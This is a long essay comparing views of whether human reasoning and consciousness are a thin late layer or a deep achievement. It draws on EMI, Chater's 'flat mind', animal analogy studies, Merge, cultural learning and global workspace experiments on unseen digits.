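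Human composers also inherit from earlier ones, and Cope thinks they mostly recombine sounds they have heard and rarely invent new ones. If so, some of the depth that Hofstadter attributed to Chopin belonged to the people Chopin learned from, which is close to the cultural view. But EMI is meant to preserve an existing style, which somebody had to develop. To rule out inheritance, we could withhold the human examples and see what ability remains. DeepMind did this for chess in 2017 with AlphaZero, which started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. An equivalent test for EMI would be to give it only music from before Chopin and see whether it arrived at a new style that people came to love. EMI has no obvious way to do that, and music, unlike chess, has no rules that determine a winner.

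The inference also fails if the machine matches the results without having the ability. Hofstadter himself raised the possibility that a program might capture a composer's shallower trademarks and miss the essence, though he was not sure that anyone could separate the two. The result of a vote after one hearing depends as much on the listeners as on the program. The same problem arises with conversation. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people think language models have passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, without being intelligent. Harder tests would help, such as whether listeners still find the mazurkas moving after hearing fifty of them, and whether the program can repair a weak passage or write something good for an occasion unlike any in its sources. If the program kept succeeding, it would become hard to maintain that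 it only imitates.

Even a machine with the full ability might work differently from a person, as Deep Blue did with its huge searches, so its victory could not show that Kasparov had won his games without thinking. Hofstadter should perhaps have been the first to object. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) describes how he had drifted away from mainstream AI because its researchers wanted machines that performed "in any way possible", whether or not they worked as people do. Successes achieved that way are poor evidence about how people think.

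To infer that the mind is shallow from a shallow machine, we would need evidence that the two work alike. For example, they might both make the same mistakes, slow down on the same problems and improve in the same way with practice. For composers, we could look at drafts to see whether a new mazurka began as pieces of old ones. Without such evidence, EMI refutes only the prediction that nothing less rich than a human life could produce music that sounds like Chopin. That prediction was a serious mistake, and Hofstadter was right to be shaken by it, but his third conclusion does not follow.

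### Chater's flat mind

Nick Chater's argument avoids this problem because it is about people. His 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat* starts with vision. Collins (2019), in *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, describes an experiment in which a computer tracks a reader's gaze and replaces every letter outside a small window around it with an x. The window can shrink to about 10 to 15 characters before the reader notices. Readers believe they are looking at a page of text when nearly all of it is x's. We also see colour poorly more than a few degrees from where we are looking, though the whole scene seems coloured.

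Chater's explanation is that whenever we wonder about some part of a scene, our eyes flick over to it and supply the answer so quickly that we think we had it all along. He believes imagination works the same way. Most people who picture a tiger as clearly as possible can say which way the stripes run on its legs and whether there are any on its belly. Chater argues that they invent each answer when the question arises, and that the tiger they pictured, however vivid, had no particular stripes until then.

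Chater then extends this to feelings, beliefs and motives. In one experiment he cites, researchers gave people adrenaline or a placebo and had them wait with an actor who was either manic or angry. The adrenaline made people more euphoric with the manic actor and more irritable with the angry one, which suggests that they were interpreting an ambiguous bodily state from what was going on around them. People will also fluently explain choices they never made, and their appetite for risk changes when an experimenter describes the same gamble as a possible loss instead of a possible gain. Chater concludes that people have no underlying attitude to risk, so trying to measure it more carefully is pointless.

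This opposes the picture of the mind as an iceberg, with a small conscious tip and a mass of similar material below the surface. On that picture, a therapist might help a patient become aware of an unconscious motive that had been steering them for years. ArtsJournal's *Your Mind Is Not Like An Iceberg* quotes Chater's objection that the tip and the mass would have to be made of the same stuff. He thinks conscious things, such as experiences and fragments of conversation, are "completely different in type" from the brain processes that retrieve memories and piece information together. In his view, each thought has a conscious result and an unconscious process that generates it, but there are no further thoughts beneath the conscious ones.

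A mind that is "flat" in Chater's sense can still be complex. He can accept Moravec's billions of neurons and everything Minsky discovered about toy blocks, since none of that machinery consists of beliefs or motives. The shallowness that worries Hofstadter is about how little machinery a mind might need, while Chater is concerned with whether the machinery contains hidden thoughts.

### What the critics find underneath

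The evidence from vision is the best part of Chater's case, and Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), in *Out With Folk Psychology, In With What?*, loved that half of the book. They mention a related finding that people shown two alternating pictures of a military aircraft, one without its engine, sometimes need up to 40 alternations to spot the difference. But the argument is less secure when extended from vision to beliefs. We can keep our answers about a page consistent by looking at it again, but we have nothing outside us to look at when we check what we think about capital punishment. If we give the same answer for twenty years, something inside us presumably accounts for it.

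Bekinschtein (2018), in a review of Chater's *The Mind Is Flat*, makes roughly this objection. He argues that something must bias a person's decisions, because they are systematic, and suggests that a desire could be an evolving memory that does this as choices come up. He agrees with Chater that conscious thoughts come one at a time, but says that automatic processing handles sights, sounds, memories and bodily signals in parallel.

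Blackmore and Troscianko think Chater's treatment of such background processing is circular. He says that the brain can make sense of only one thing at a time, yet people can walk while they talk. He answers that finding a path is automatic and involves no real interpretation. But the only reason it doesn't count as interpretation seems to be that the walker is not attending to it. They also complain that mental depths "creep right back in" during the second half of the book, as when Chater compares thoughts to water cutting channels that guide later thoughts. They still accept his main point, because several brain networks could run at once without amounting to an unconscious mind full of secret motives.

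The cognitive scientist Jim Davies goes further in Nautilus' *Many of Our Beliefs Are Unconscious* (2018). To turn a bicycle right, riders first steer slightly left, and most don't believe this when told. This shows that a skill can rely on unconscious memory, but Chater could reasonably call that a brain process and not a belief. Davies' better example is a driver called Pat, who is planning dinner as she approaches a red light. The car in the left lane is signalling left, so she pulls into the right lane. Some part of her mind has apparently worked out that the other driver would hold her up while waiting for oncoming traffic.

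Chater's answer is that the brain runs on "precedents, not principles". He says each thought leaves a trace in memory, and these traces shape later thoughts. On this account, a chess grandmaster connects the position on the board with a huge number of remembered ones, rather than looking unusually far ahead. Pat may have been stuck behind many cars turning left, and those memories could be enough to make her go right without any hidden reasoning. We could try to separate the two explanations by putting drivers in situations unlike any they have met, where a few simple inferences would tell them what to do. If they chose well while their attention was elsewhere, precedents would look like a poor explanation.

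Davies also argues that a memory that can become conscious, such as the fact that an eggplant is a food, must already have the same form as a conscious thought. That does not follow, since a music file contains no sound but becomes sound when we play it.

But Chater's answer brings him closer to his critics than the book's rhetoric suggests. In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) distinguish a belief from the conscious episodes that express it, and treat the belief as an underlying state that governs what we do. If a memory trace reliably makes me set off before the shop shuts, tell a friend when it shuts and feel surprised to find it open late, it seems to count as a belief in their sense. Chater is more persuasive about attitudes that shift with the wording of a question than about ordinary beliefs like this one.

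Collins adds two objections about evidence. First, Chater cites a study in which a small American flag in the corner of a survey shifted people's political attitudes, supposedly for eight months, but a large replication project had already found no immediate effect. Second, behavioural traits, including attitudes to risk, are partly heritable, and identical twins resemble each other even when they grow up apart. Memories of past thoughts cannot easily explain that resemblance, because the twins have different pasts. Genes may influence bodily reactions or temperament without storing a preference anywhere, but that would still mean something stable lies beneath the improvising.

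### People on autopilot

Sarah Constantin makes a more modest argument, about only what people do when they are not paying attention. *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (Constantin, 2019) was a response to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When she skimmed the model's samples, they looked entirely normal. When she concentrated, she noticed contradictions. Unicorns with one distinctive horn had four horns a sentence later, and a morning mist cleared as "the day turned to dusk". Some people she knew could not find anything wrong even when she asked them to look. She concluded that the model could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot".

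Constantin thinks much of our talk works this way too. She quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that most of his students learn which words tend to go together rather than the concepts behind them, so they go wrong when the answer to an exam question does not sound right. He calls this style of talking "babbling". Constantin interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem.

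This evidence is all anecdotal. Several readers replied that they could easily tell how clever someone was from casual conversation, and Constantin conceded that she had probably overestimated how universal her own experience was. Missing nonsense while skimming also shows only that we were not checking, not that we would have written the nonsense ourselves. Similarly, the Eastman faculty's mistake did not show how they composed.

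Still, most people will recognise the experience of reaching the bottom of a page without having taken in the argument. If Constantin is right, fluent language is a much weaker sign of reasoning than it seems, and people reason less often than they suppose. Deliberate reasoning would then be thin in the sense that it is rare, but it would not be easy, since on her account people need it to catch errors in fluent text. In 2019 she also thought that machine learning generally could not do it, but that is no longer true. Reading on autopilot is not computationally simple either, since even a bored reader relies on a good deal of unconscious competence.

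## The case that reasoning is a deep achievement, of the brain or of culture

A reader who slows down and notices that a text describes one-horned unicorns as having four horns is using an ability that a skimming reader is not. Defenders of the deep-reasoning view try to identify this ability, and argue that an animal could see and move superbly without ever acquiring it. Supporters of the cultural view also think human reasoning is a great achievement, but they credit it mostly to many generations of people learning from one another.

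### What Brooks's robots could not do

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He read Brooks as claiming that 97% of what people do needs no concepts, and he conceded much of this. Someone doing a jigsaw, for example, can look for a corner or a curve that fits the gap, and can try a piece if unsure. A correct piece never spoils a later move, so the player need not think ahead. Kirsh calls such activity situation-determined, because what the person can perceive at each moment is enough to determine what to do next.

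Control layers like those in Brooks's robots might be enough for pouring and stirring tea, but a person making tea for guests also needs to know how many people are waiting in the parlour and whether a stack of cups will fall on the way there. Neither can be seen from the kitchen. Kirsh lists five kinds of task that need more than present perception: predicting what others will do, preparing for distant or future events, using information from another point of view (as in following a recipe), solving a problem before acting, and doing things that the surroundings do not prompt, such as much of conversation.

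He thinks these tasks need concepts. On his definition, a creature with the concept *red* can pick out what a red apple and red paint have in common, and can consider whether something else might be red. A control layer can't do this. A robot might find drink cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny curved surface. That method doesn't work for a coffee cup, so its engineers add a layer for cups, and later another for flyswatters. Each new layer works only for the objects its designers had in mind. Even if they notice what cans and cups have in common and build that in, the robot still lacks the concept, because it was the designers who used it.

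Advice is particularly hard for a layered robot to use. If you hear that a friend has broken both legs, you expect crutches, and may recognise your friend from further away as a result. You can do this because you can combine the news with whatever you already know about broken legs. The designers of a layered robot would have to foresee each such combination.

This is a good argument against Brooks but a weaker one against Moravec, who always expected robots to need detailed models of the world. It also isn't specific to deliberate reasoning. As evidence that concepts can work quickly, Kirsh points out that a speaker chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, without noticing. Many of the concepts he defends could therefore belong to unconscious competence. To show that reasoning is a separate achievement, someone would have to find a kind of thinking that animals with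 excellent perception lack.

### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that human and animal minds differ in kind, and not just in degree as Darwin held, because only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. A nest looks nothing like a doghouse, but it plays the same role. On this account, other animals are very good at noticing what things look like and which events go together, but they do not represent a role separately from whatever fills it.

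Psychologists often test animals for this with relational matching. The animal sees a sample pair, such as AA, and has to choose BB over CD, because BB is also a pair of identical things. If the sample is EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Several species can learn the task, at least when the displays contain many items. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could succeed without any idea of sameness, by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the sample.

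The usual measure of variety is Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the display that each kind of icon takes up. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and two different icons have only 1. So if the display shrinks from sixteen icons to two, an animal that relies on variety should do as well as before when the icons are the same and much worse when they differ. Joël Fagot and colleagues tested this with two baboons and two people. With two icons, the baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials but did as well as before on the "same" trials, while the people's performance hardly changed.

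Another group of baboons had already learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they could reliably judge whether two new objects belonged to the same category. Someone who understood what "same" means would presumably learn to apply it to these categories much faster.

Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming, who study animal cognition, made a strong reply in a commentary published with the article. Flemming's rhesus monkeys had learned to tell "same" from "different" with six items, and they did no worse when the number dropped to two. Yet these monkeys never learned relational matching, even over thousands of trials. If matching required only an estimate of variety, they should have learned it. Chimpanzees can do relational matching with pairs, so Thompson and Flemming conclude that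 chimpanzees have a further ability, perhaps to treat "same" as a label that they can match as they would an object. Penn and colleagues could answer that matching requires making two estimates and comparing them, which is harder than making one but still isn't analogy.

More recent work has made the boundary harder to draw. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) trained two hooded crows to choose the card that matched a sample. The crows then saw choices that shared no relevant feature with the sample, and they got food whichever card they picked, so the rewards could not teach them the answer. In their first sessions, they chose the card showing the same relation as the sample about 78% of the time. The experimenters warn that crows may not solve the task as humans do, and their paper *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously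 perceive relations-between-relations?* suggests that success may depend on the kind of matching the birds learned beforehand.

The crow results make it hard to maintain that only apes and people can match relations without specific training. But they do not refute the claim about roles, because both shapes in an identical pair play the same role. A better test would use a relation such as chasing, where it matters who does what to whom. The best evidence that an animal can understand analogies of that sort comes from one chimpanzee, Sarah, who judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody had repeated this result by 2008.

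Penn and colleagues also argue that the human ability would be hard for a brain to implement. To distinguish the thought that John loves Mary from the thought that Mary loves John, a brain has to connect John with the role of lover and Mary with the role of beloved. It also has to keep the people and roles free to recombine. LISA, a computer model that Holyoak developed with John Hummel, does this through timing. The units for "John" and "lover" fire together, and those for "Mary" and "beloved" fire together at a different moment. The modellers added this mechanism to a simpler system that stores fixed combinations, and it was quite hard to get both the roles and their flexibility right. Penn and colleagues infer that the ability probably did not arise simply from having a bigger brain.

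That is at most suggestive, because something can be hard to build into one kind of artificial network and still be easy for evolution. We also can't infer the size of the evolutionary step from the size of today's gap. Thomas Suddendorf, in another commentary on Penn and colleagues, pointed out that the gap would have been much smaller 40,000 years ago, when Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis* were alive. Evolution may have crossed it in many modest steps, with all the intermediate species now extinct. Penn and colleagues accept that the ability evolved gradually, and that it sits on top of older systems and reinterprets their output. They therefore agree with Moravec about how the layers are arranged, but disagree with him about how much evolution went into the top one.

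### Logic underneath deliberate reasoning

Moravec and Penn both assume that the lower layers work quite differently from reasoning. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) argue that these layers are often not so different. They defend the language-of-thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous in 1975. It holds that minds represent the world in structured symbols that work somewhat like sentences, but not in English or any other spoken language.

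Quilty-Dunn and colleagues give six marks of such a system, which can be illustrated by the thought that a bottle is not green. The thought has separate parts for the bottle and for green. The part for green keeps its identity in other thoughts, such as that a frog is green. The thought applies a predicate to a subject, so it can be true or false, and it contains a logical operator, "not". It can serve as a premise in inferences. Its content can be abstract, since it need not specify the bottle's shape. They expect the six marks to occur together, though a system need not have them all, and they deliberately look for them in places that seem unlike language.

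One of these is vision. People can keep track of a moving object while forgetting its colour, and they sometimes remember one object's colour as belonging to another. This makes sense if the visual system uses one symbol for the object and another for its colour. It would be odd if the system stored each object as a little picture, because a picture's colour can't be separated from its shape. Vision also seems to represent relations separately from the things related. People searching for a picture of a phone in a cup may wrongly respond to an egg in a pan, but are less likely to respond to a book on a table.

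Other evidence comes from animals. In one test, an experimenter hides one reward in each of two pairs of cups, then reveals that one cup is empty. An animal that can reason "A or B, not A, therefore B" will choose the other cup in that pair, which must hold a reward, over the cups in the other pair, which each have only an even chance. The test uses four cups because, with only two, an animal could succeed by avoiding the empty one. An African grey parrot called Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial of a modified version, beating five-year-old children. Baboons had more moderate success. Even bumblebees can recognise by sight objects they have only touched in the dark, which suggests that they represent shape in a form not tied to either sense.

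People also seem to be sensitive to logic when they are not asked to judge it. Suppose they read that all birds fly and that penguins are birds, and then have to say whether it is believable that penguins fly. They are slower to reject the statement when it follows from what they have read than when it does not, even when they have to hold other things in memory.

If this reading is right, the layers are not sharply divided, because perception and fast, automatic judgement already used some of the machinery of logic. That supports one part of the thin-layer view, since deliberate reasoning might have needed little that was new. But it fits poorly with Moravec's claim that high-level thought is a stunt for which our neurons are badly wired, and with Penn and colleagues' view that separate roles are one of the things special to human thought. Penn and colleagues could reply that the best evidence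 for such roles in vision comes from humans, and that the visual systems of other animals may lack them.

This interpretation is disputed. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, who did much of the research on logic without language, doubts their stronger conclusions. An animal facing the cups might imagine one possibility at a time without having any symbol for "or", so a correct choice doesn't establish that it used logic. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, objects that the separate parts, stable roles and logical operators proposed by the hypothesis all lead to predictions that fit human thinking poorly. He considers the hypothesis a better account of how people ought to think than of how they do.

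### A small change with large effects

The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky argue in *Why Only Us* (2016) that one small change made language possible. It gave a human ancestor an operation called Merge, which takes two items, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y}. The result is itself an item, so Merge can combine it with another. For example, it can combine "read" and "books" into {read, books}, then add "will" to get {will, {read, books}}, and so on without limit. They think that Merge first helped those who had it to think and plan, and that speech came later.

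Their evidence is that grammar follows this nesting even where word order would be simpler to use. In "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", "instinctively" has to go with the main verb, "swim", although "fly" is closer, because "fly" is inside the phrase "birds that fly". Children never seem to try picking the nearest verb, although that rule would be much easier to compute from a string of sounds.

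Merge is extremely shallow in the sense that it is a simple method, and it is also recent by their dates, which fall between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. Yet it would turn a limited stock of concepts into an unlimited range of thoughts. Chomsky has suggested that even counting comes from Merge. So someone could accept Moravec's claims that reasoning is late and needed little new machinery, and still reject his word "veneer", because a small addition can change what everything beneath it can do.

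But an operation that takes one line to write may need a lot of machinery in the brain, as the trouble with LISA suggests. Merge also needs word-like concepts to combine, and Berwick and Chomsky admit that where these came from is a mystery. The ability to handle nesting may not be wholly new either, since other animals seem to have it to some degree. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, carrion crows arranged brackets so that one pair sat inside another, as in ( [ ] ), about 40% of the time when they first saw the lists. They did this more often than they crossed the pairs, and about as well as three- and four-year-old children. Monkeys needed extra training to do the same. This is weak evidence against Merge, because arranging two pairs of brackets is far from unlimited nesting.

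### What people learn from one another

Kirsh ended his reply to Brooks by suggesting instead that people developed higher mental skills so quickly because information spreads much faster through culture than through genes. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has spent much of his career on a version of this idea. In a passage quoted by Penn and colleagues, Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy predicted that if a child survived alone on a desert island until adulthood, that person's cognitive skills would differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much".

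Nobody can run that experiment, but Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues tested a related idea in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007). They gave a long series of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, tested how well they understood space, quantity and causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone else was trying to do.

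| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

In one social task, an adult showed how to open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children tended to copy the adult, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it. But the children were not ahead on the physical tasks, as they should have been if humans simply had more general intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these let children acquire their other abilities.

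The equal scores on physical tasks are less striking because the researchers chose children of an age at which their physical skills would be about the same as a chimpanzee's, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). The children's lead on the social tasks is more informative, though they had the advantage of dealing with their own species. None of the tasks required much deliberate reasoning, so the study supports a claim about what children bring to learning but does not show how much of their later reasoning is learned.

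The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people owe their success more to accumulated know-how than to working things out. One example in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the remaining poison could cause serious disease years later. A clever cook who tested each step might therefore drop the steps that prevent the later disease. Henrich concludes that people often do better by copying a procedure faithfully without understanding it. If so, much of what looks like the product of reasoning came from many small changes that people happened to keep.

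Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She thinks we learn from others how to think as well as what to think, and her model is reading. Skilled readers recognise words automatically, using particular parts of the brain, yet writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced genes for reading. Heyes argues that children also learn to imitate, to understand other minds and to use language from the people around them. On her account, genes contribute more general things, such as attention to faces and voices and a greater capacity to learn. Tomasello, by contrast, thinks children are born with a special motivation to share goals and attention.

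Some of the best evidence about deliberate reasoning comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who visited Uzbek villages in the early 1930s. He told people that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and asked what colour the bears there were. One villager without schooling replied that he had seen only a black bear and did not talk about what he had not seen. People with a little schooling answered easily. School may mostly teach a willingness to accept a stranger's premises for the sake of argument, rather than logic. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that unschooled Brazilian adults reasoned much better from such premises when the story took place on a distant planet.

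### Reason as a tool for argument

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose, in a 2011 paper and in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), that reason evolved to help people justify themselves, persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. Its bias towards our own side would be a serious defect if it had evolved to improve our private beliefs. The bias would matter less in a debate, because each person can look for reasons on their own side and leave the others to find the flaws.

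They cite a well-known puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back, and people have to choose the cards that could prove it false. Most pick E, often with 4, but the right answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone and 75% of groups got it right. In a 2016 study, Mercier, Emmanuel Trouche and others asked people to judge their own earlier arguments, presented as someone else's. More than half of those who were fooled rejected the arguments.

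These results show that we are better at criticising other people's arguments than at checking our own. They are weaker evidence about why reason evolved, because an ability that evolved for solving problems alone could also benefit from a second opinion. The psychologist Jonathan Evans replied in 2011 that reasoning is "for thinking, not just for arguing", since people also use it to imagine possible futures and choose between them. Penn and colleagues had already made a similar point about relational reasoning, which would help a tool-using ape among scheming rivals even if the ape could not tell anyone its thoughts. Mercier and Sperber's account fits the cultural view only partly, because they think reason evolved as an ability of individual brains, though one that works properly only in company.

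### Costly for a brain or for a society

Long multiplication relies on place-value notation and a zero, which people took thousands of years to develop and a child now learns to use in a few years at school. On the cultural view, the upper layer was hard for societies to build, because they had to invent, preserve and pass on a huge number of such tools, but it is easy for each new learner to acquire. On the deep-reasoning view, most of the difficulty lies in the learner's brain, which needs special machinery for roles and relations before any of these lessons can make sense.

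Penn and colleagues argue that language and culture alone cannot explain the difference between human and animal minds. Several commentators on their article were less sure. Louise Barrett suggested that the human cognitive revolution might have happened outside the head, and Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, proposed that the gap might be a product of external symbol systems. Brain damage provides some evidence against the idea that people reason *in* language. Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported in 2005 that three men who had lost most of their grammar could still do sums in which brackets changed the answer. But the men had learned arithmetic before they lost their grammar, so language and teaching may still be necessary for acquiring an ability that the brain can later use without them.

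Animals provide the opposite test, because people can give them some of the culture without the human brain. Training evidently helps. The crows matched relations after learning to match identical cards, and some early successes with chimpanzees came after they had learned to use plastic tokens as symbols. But teaching has never produced a chimpanzee that can do long multiplication. The cultural view can explain this if apes are poor at learning from others, as the toddlers' lead suggests, but then it too requires an important change in the brain. That change might be in how children learn from people, with reasoning one of the things they learn, or in how they represent relations. To tell which, we would need to know whether an animal that learned from people as readily as a child does could see what a nest and a doghouse have in common.

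## Whether consciousness is a late surface or an old foundation

A crow that matches one pair of identical shapes to another may or may not experience anything while it does so, and we can't tell which from its score. Consciousness might therefore occupy a different place in the mind from reasoning. Some writers think it is a thin surface over unconscious work. Others think it does a job that no unconscious process can do, and still others think it is far older than reasoning and depends on parts of the brain that we share with fish. These views conflict less than they seem to, partly because their defenders mean different things by "consciousness". Those who say it does a special job usually have evidence about access consciousness, whereas those who say it is ancient mean phenomenal consciousness, or experience itself.

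### The brain's simplified picture of itself

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to the desktop on a computer screen. A user can drag a document to the bin without knowing what happens on the disk, and the icons are useful because they leave out nearly all of that detail. Dennett thought the brain presents its own activity to itself in a similarly simplified form, which he called a "user illusion". On his account, many processes run side by side in the brain and constantly revise their interpretations of events. There is no inner theatre where sights and thoughts come together for somebody to watch, although we seem to have one.

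In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett discussed an experiment with two coloured spots. A red spot flashes and, a fraction of a second later, a green one flashes nearby. People see a single spot that moves and turns green about halfway, although the brain had no information about the second colour until the green spot appeared. Perhaps the brain delayed the experience until it had both colours, or perhaps it rewrote the memory afterwards. Dennett argued that no evidence could decide between these explanations, because both lead to the same reports, and that there is no further fact about when the experience took place.

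Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, proposes a more specific mechanism, the attention schema. Having a model of something makes it easier to control, and the brain has a rough model of the body that helps it control the limbs. Graziano thinks the brain also has a rough model of its own attention, the process by which some signals get much more processing than others. This model leaves out the neurons and the competition between signals, and represents attention as a simple inner grasp of things. When we describe our minds, we draw on this model and say that we are aware. He compares the simplification to how we see white light as brightness without colour, though it is physically a mixture of colours.

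Both theories try to explain why people say they have an inner life that no physical description captures. The usual objection is that a report of experience is not the experience. A recording of someone saying "it hurts" does not have toothache, and explaining how the recording works would not explain toothache. With most illusions we can separate how things seem from how they are, but with toothache, how it seems is what we wanted to explain. Dennett answered that our conviction that something has been left out is itself a judgement, which the brain would produce whether or not anything had been left out. This is a good reply to someone who treats the conviction as proof, but it doesn't show that nothing is missing. I think both theories are better supported as accounts of access than of experience.

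### A rainbow that changes nothing

In *Chasing the Rainbow*, the psychologists David Oakley and Peter Halligan (2017) accept that experience is real but deny that it does anything. They describe unconscious executive systems that select the most relevant results from everything the brain is working on and assemble them into a running "personal narrative" about a self that sees, wants and decides. The narrative goes into autobiographical memory, and people share parts of it through speech, writing and art. In their view, experience only accompanies the narrative, as a rainbow accompanies sunlight passing through rain without affecting the weather.

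Oakley and Halligan give the example of the children's author Enid Blyton, who would sit down at her typewriter with no plan and wait for the first sentence. Her characters sometimes made jokes she felt she could never have thought of herself. Oakley and Halligan think all thought arrives like this, including careful reasoning. When someone works through a problem, more of the intermediate results enter the narrative, but unconscious systems produce all of them.

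In this model, only experience has no causal role. The narrative is close to access consciousness, and Oakley and Halligan think sharing it gave our ancestors an evolutionary advantage by helping them predict one another's behaviour and build a culture. *Conscious and nonconscious thought* similarly proposes that a thought becomes conscious when the brain treats it as a possible report to another mind like its own.

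Part of their evidence is Benjamin Libet's finding from the 1980s that brain activity preparing a movement starts before people become aware of intending to move. But a late intention to move a hand does not show that a week of toothache plays no part in a decision to see the dentist. The rainbow comparison also fails, because rainbows make people stop and reach for their cameras, while experience in this model cannot affect what people do. Oakley and Halligan accept that people's experience does not cause what they say about it. They would then have written the same paper if they had never experienced anything, so it is hard to see how the paper could be evidence that experience exists.

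### One stage and many processes

Global workspace theory gives consciousness a job. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory about neurons. It is meant to explain how a brain in which many specialised processes run at once can concentrate on one thing. Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, wrote out a version precise enough to count as the design of a machine. Suppose that somebody is adding up a bill when the toast starts to burn:

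1. Many processes work in parallel without awareness. One identifies smells, another retrieves sums from memory.
2. Each process submits a short summary of its result, with a number for how important the result is.
3. The summaries compete in a kind of knockout tournament until only one remains, in this case the smell of burning.
4. The winner enters a short-term memory that holds a single item, and from there goes out to every process at once.
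5. The processes respond to it. Memory supplies the toast, the speech system can now produce "something's burning", and the movement system plans a route to the kitchen. Their results enter the next tournament.

For *N* processes, the tournament has at most 3 log₂ *N* rounds. Blum and Blum attribute about ten million columns of cells to the human cortex, and a tournament among that many processes would take fewer than 70 rounds. A very narrow stage can therefore serve millions of processes.

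In Dehaene's version, the broadcast is a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, that spreads over long-distance connections between the front of the brain and other high-level areas. An unseen word or number can still affect the areas that process it, but does not set off this burst.

Anything in the workspace is access-conscious almost by definition. Blum and Blum define conscious awareness in their machine as the moment when all the processes receive the broadcast, but note that this does not yet explain the *feeling* of awareness. They try to explain the feeling through the machine's rich inner language and its constant predictions, but this claim is much more debatable.

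### Adding two to an unseen digit

If the theory is right, people should be unable to do some tasks with information that never reaches the workspace. Dehaene (2009), in *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, suggests three candidates: keeping information in mind for more than a moment, acting on one's own initiative, and combining mental operations in new ways. He and Jérôme Sackur tested the third in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009).

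They showed people a 2, 4, 6 or 8, masked to keep it out of awareness, and made them choose an answer anyway. People did better than chance at naming the digit, adding two to it or subtracting two from it, and judging whether it was larger or smaller than 5. But when they had to add two and then compare the result with 5, they did no better than guessing. The 4 is a useful test of whether people did the addition. Someone who skipped it would still be right about a 2 but wrong about a 4, because 4 is smaller than 5 and 4 + 2 is larger.

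The two steps interfered with each other even when people could see the digit. The comparison began before the addition had finished, and at first it used the original digit instead of the sum. Sackur and Dehaene describe chaining as slow, effortful and imperfect. On this evidence, deliberate reasoning is a string of steps that people could each perform unconsciously, and awareness lets the result of one step feed into the next. Reasoning would then be a thin layer, but awareness would be essential to it.

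A less interesting explanation is that an unseen digit provides too weak a signal to survive two steps. Suppose each step is right 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and two errors cancel out. The final answer is then right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, which is very hard to tell from chance. People might need a stronger signal from the digit, rather than awareness of it, to complete both steps.

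De Lange, van Gaal and colleagues (2011), in *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*, showed people five arrows, one after another, and asked whether more of them pointed left or right. One kind of mask left the arrows easy to see and another made them very hard to see. In a separate test, both kinds of arrow sped up a response by about the same amount (50 and 55 milliseconds), so the signals seem to have been about equally strong. People could add up the barely visible arrows to some extent, and were right 73% of the time when all five agreed. When the earlier arrows had already given a clear answer, people relied less on the last one, but only if the arrows were easy to see. Awareness apparently changed how they used the information. This gives Dehaene some support, though the arrows were not completely invisible and adding up arrows is not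 the same as chaining two operations.

However, *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* cites studies in which people combined the meanings of two numbers they did not consciously see. Unconscious processing can therefore combine two pieces of information, even if it cannot build on the result.

The two explanations may be similar. Dehaene suggests that access might just be the accumulation of evidence to a higher threshold than an ordinary response requires. An early error in a long calculation spoils everything that follows, so a stage that makes each result reliable before the next step uses it would help. All of this concerns access to information. Nobody measured whether the experience of seeing a digit, as distinct from having access to it, affected the sum.

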